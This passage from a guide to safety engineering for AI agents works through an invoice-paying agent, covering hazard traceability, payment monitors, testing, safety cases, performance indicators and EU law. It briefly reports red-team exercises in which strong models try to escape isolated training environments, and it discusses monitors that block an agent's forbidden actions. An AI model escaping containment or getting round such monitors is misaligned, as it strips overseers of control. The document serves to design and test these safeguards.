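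2. Every hazard leads to a constraint, or to a written reason for having none.
3. Every constraint leads to an enforcement point and a test.
4. Every assumption leads to a person who watches it.

The order of the checks matters because a loss with no hazards also has no constraints or tests, so the later checks would find nothing wrong. Any reason given for having no constraint should include the name of the person who accepted the risk.

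An enforcement point is where something stops an action or makes it happen. In Osborne and colleagues' method, a safety requirement can apply to the sensors, detection, the decision-making algorithm or the surrounding infrastructure. The requirement "The robot shall not hit people at blind corners" is therefore incomplete until the team decides whether the robot must slow down or the building needs a beacon at each corner.

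The reviewer should also trace a few rules in the running software back to the hazards they address. A rule with no corresponding hazard may be obsolete, or it may protect against something the team forgot to write down.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay supplier invoices of up to €10,000, about 1,000 a month. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with the purchase order and calls a payment tool. It can read the company's register of suppliers and their bank accounts but cannot change it. Here is part of the team's traceability table:

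| Loss | Hazard | Constraint, or reason for none | Enforcement point | Test | Assumption (and who watches it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a fraudster | Agent pays into an account that isn't the supplier's | Pay only into the account in the register | Check in front of the payment tool | 200 invoices with altered account numbers | The register is correct (finance controller) |
| Company overpays | Agent pays an invoice twice | One payment per supplier and invoice number | Payment database | 100 invoices submitted again | Suppliers never reuse a number (accounts clerk) |
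| Company overpays | Agent pays more than €20 above the order | Ask a clerk first | Check in front of the payment tool | 100 inflated invoices | Orders state the right price (purchasing manager) |
| Company overpays | Agent pays up to €20 above the order | None: a query costs more than it recovers (accepted by the finance director) | Not needed | Not needed | Overcharges are honest mistakes (purchasing manager) |
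| A supplier stops deliveries | An approved invoice is unpaid on its due date | Pay two days before the due date | | 50 ordinary invoices, all paid on time | Agent reads due dates correctly (accounts clerk) |

The rule about late payment has no enforcement point. The check in front of the payment tool acts only when the agent proposes a payment, so it cannot detect an invoice that the agent has forgotten. The 50 punctual payments show that the agent usually pays on time, but not that anything would correct it if it didn't. To close the gap, the team could add a program that sends a clerk, every morning, any unpaid approved invoices due within two days. The right way to test this program is to make the agent skip an invoice.

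The reviewer can also check the reason for tolerating small overcharges. If 2 per cent of invoices, or 20 a month, are too high by €8 on average, the company loses €160 a month. Querying them at half an hour each would take 10 hours, so tolerating them is cheaper if an hour of a clerk's time costs more than €16. That could change if a supplier discovered the tolerance and added €20 to every invoice, so the purchasing manager should watch each supplier's monthly total.

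Software can check that every cell has an entry, but not that the entry is right. The reviewer can test the entries by picking a few rows and trying to cause the loss without breaking the rule. For example, a fraudster who persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank account in the register will receive the next payment, even though the agent obeyed every constraint. The finance controller therefore has to confirm each change with the supplier, using a phone number that the company already had.

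### What each kind of evidence shows

A model checker explores every state of a model and either finds no violation or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. If an earlier design had let the invoice agent update the register, the checker could have returned a counterexample in which an email announces a new bank account for a supplier, the agent updates the register, and the agent pays the next invoice into the new account.

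The checker finds this sequence only if the team has set it to look for the hazard, which is money going to somebody other than the supplier. If the team had checked only whether the agent ever pays into an account outside the register, it would have found no violation. The reviewer should therefore read the property the team checked as well as the result.

Some counterexamples depend on a step that the real system cannot take. The team can then correct the model by removing that step, but the reviewer should ask how the team knows the step is impossible, because removing a possible step would also make the counterexample disappear. A check that finds no counterexample covers only the modelled steps, as with the Alloy check of the calendar agent.

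Tests run the real software, but Schirmer notes that they examine only preselected scenarios and give no formal guarantee. To check that the monitor blocks forbidden payments, the team should send some straight to it. If the agent is only given ordinary work, a well-behaved LLM may never propose a forbidden payment, and the test would then pass even with the monitor switched off. The test values should lie on both sides of each limit, such as €20.00 and €20.01 above the order.

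Somebody should also test the system by attacking it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using teams of the company's strongest models to try to reach the internet or escape the isolated environments where it trains models. If they fail, that is evidence about those models, but a stronger one may still find a way out.

A monitor that refused every payment would block all the forbidden ones, so the reviewer also needs evidence that necessary work still succeeds. The team could run last month's 1,000 invoices through a copy of the system, once without the monitor and once with it. Suppose the agent handles 970 correctly without the monitor and 940 with it. If 25 of the 30 additional failures occur because suppliers print their account numbers with spaces, the team can make the monitor ignore spaces when it compares account numbers, which doesn't weaken the rule. Before running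 the test, the team should decide how many failures are acceptable.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. For example, the team can let the bank make a payment but block the confirmation, so that the agent tries again. The payment database prevents a second payment only if it records the invoice number before contacting the bank. If it waits for the confirmation, the supplier receives the money twice. The test in the table, which resubmits 100 invoices while everything works, would not reveal this fault. Fault injection covers only the faults that somebody chose, so the reviewer should compare those faults with the causes in the hazard analysis.

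Field data come from the agent in real use and can include events that nobody modelled or tested. Schirmer describes offline monitoring, in which software checks the complete record of a run after it has ended and can go through it several times. Before enforcing a new rule, the team could apply it to last year's payments to see which ones it would have blocked. But the team learns of a problem from field data only after it has occurred, and it takes years of operation without a loss to support a claim that the probability of loss is very small.

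### The safety case

A safety case explains why test results are sufficient, which the results do not do on their own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that payment errors cost the company at most €5,000 a year on average, for invoices of up to €10,000 from registered suppliers. It could rest on four smaller claims:

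- The team looked for hazards systematically, and somebody outside the team reviewed the list.
- If the agent obeys the constraints and the assumptions hold, it stays out of the hazards, apart from those that the company has accepted.
- The enforcement points make the agent obey.
- Somebody will notice in time if an assumption fails.

The case also has to state the residual risk, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. Small overcharges cost €1,920 a year. If the team expects one successful fraud in ten years, at the limit of €10,000, that adds €1,000 a year. The total of €2,920 is below €5,000, but the estimate for fraud is little more than a guess, so the reviewer can ask how wrong it may be. The main claim would still hold with three such frauds in ten years, but not with four.

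Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, use the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in the argument or evidence that could invalidate the main claim. It may come from weak evidence, from smaller claims that are not enough to support the larger one, or from a design assumption that fails in use. To find such gaps, engineers write challenge claims and look for evidence that supports them. One challenge for the invoice agent would be "the agent misreads some invoice numbers, so the database treats a duplicate as a new invoice". The team can test this by submitting the same invoice as a clean file and as a poor scan.

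People who write safety cases usually want the system approved. A case with no challenge claims should therefore worry a reviewer more than one with a few unresolved doubts, provided the doubts are small enough to count as residual risk.

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues and treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

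### Safety performance indicators

A safety case can become false after approval, so UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires a team to keep checking the case. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address. A company can use the same approach for an office agent, although the standard was written with vehicles in mind.

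The standard's main tool for this is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold, linked to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the measurement hasn't crossed it.

Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, such as payments into the wrong account. Leading indicators are meant to warn of a serious loss before it happens. Ratiu and colleagues explain that UL 4600 does not allow a team to rely on lagging indicators alone.

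For the invoice agent, a useful leading indicator is how often the monitor blocks a payment because the account is wrong. Suppose that, according to the safety case, the agent proposes such a payment for at most one invoice in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those proposals. With 12,000 invoices a year, the company should expect at most about one wrong payment every 83 years. If the monitor starts blocking 20 payments per 1,000 invoices, the company should expect one about every four years. A team that counted only wrong payments would not see this change, because none has happened yet.

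When an indicator crosses its threshold, the team has to find the cause, and may have to limit the system in the meantime. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list responses from driving more slowly to closing off certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. The invoice company could lower the agent's payment limit to €1,000, restrict it to long-standing suppliers, or stop it. How quickly the team must respond depends partly on how many copies of the system are in use, because a larger fleet encounters the same danger sooner.

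Ratiu and colleagues also examine what could go wrong with the indicators. Their first challenge claim is that no set of indicators can be sufficient in an open world, and nobody can disprove this in advance. They propose further indicators that monitor the first set. One records every loss that occurred without an earlier warning from any indicator in the first set. This cannot prevent the first such loss, but it keeps the team from treating that loss as bad luck. They present their argument as initial work, so it provides little evidence of how often leading indicators give a warning early enough to act on.

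### What must reopen the analysis

Some events should make the team return to the hazard analysis even if every indicator is within its threshold.

| Event | Example for the invoice agent | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can now issue refunds | The control structure, with every way a refund can go wrong |
| A new model version | The vendor replaces the LLM | Tests, fault injection and the expected rate of bad proposals |
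| A new setting | A foreign subsidiary starts using the agent | Losses, operating conditions and assumptions |
| A near miss | A clerk happens to spot a payment to a fraudster | The row that should have prevented it, or the missing row |
| A violated assumption | A supplier restarts its invoice numbers every January | Every constraint that relies on the assumption |

The traceability table reduces the work in some of these cases. If a supplier reuses invoice numbers, the team can use the table to find the constraint that relies on unique numbers and change it to include the year. The table is less helpful with a new tool, because it does not yet include the tool's hazards.

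The monitor's rules still apply when the LLM is updated, since they do not depend on it, but the new version may propose wrong accounts more often, or repeat a blocked call where the old one asked for help. A vendor may also replace a model without changing its name, so the team should record the exact version with every test result. UL 4600 similarly requires a team to identify the configuration that each indicator's data came from, and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators.

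OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of reopening an analysis in response to field data. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. By OpenAI's own assessment, improving the model on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in use. The procedure is sound because a near miss should lead to a test that would have caught it.

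### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike Singapore's advisory framework for agents. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take account of data gathered after the system goes on sale. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and judge the residual risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand.

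A provider could meet Article 9 with a constraint model or with other measures that reduce the risk enough, since the article does not require formal constraints. The traceability table and the safety case would give an inspector much of what the article requires.

Many office agents fall outside this duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the fields in which stand-alone systems can count as high-risk, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying invoices is not among them, but an agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered.

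The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A team that replaces the LLM in an older high-risk agent therefore has to consider whether the change ends the exemption, as well as assess its technical effects.

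Under the same regulation, most of the AI Act, including Article 9, no longer applies directly to machinery such as the runway robot. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires manufacturers to assess hazards and reduce risks. It comes closer to a constraint model than the AI Act does. A control system with evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This is a limit on states and actions, but the law does not require anyone to write it as a formula or prove that it holds, and a manufacturer might enforce part of it with a fence.

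Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The EU cited the delay in these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. After the postponement took effect, White & Case reported that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still being developed. Machine builders may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until there are equivalent ones for machinery, but this helps only once the AI Act's standards are available. Until then, a manufacturer has to justify its choice of methods to whoever assesses the product.
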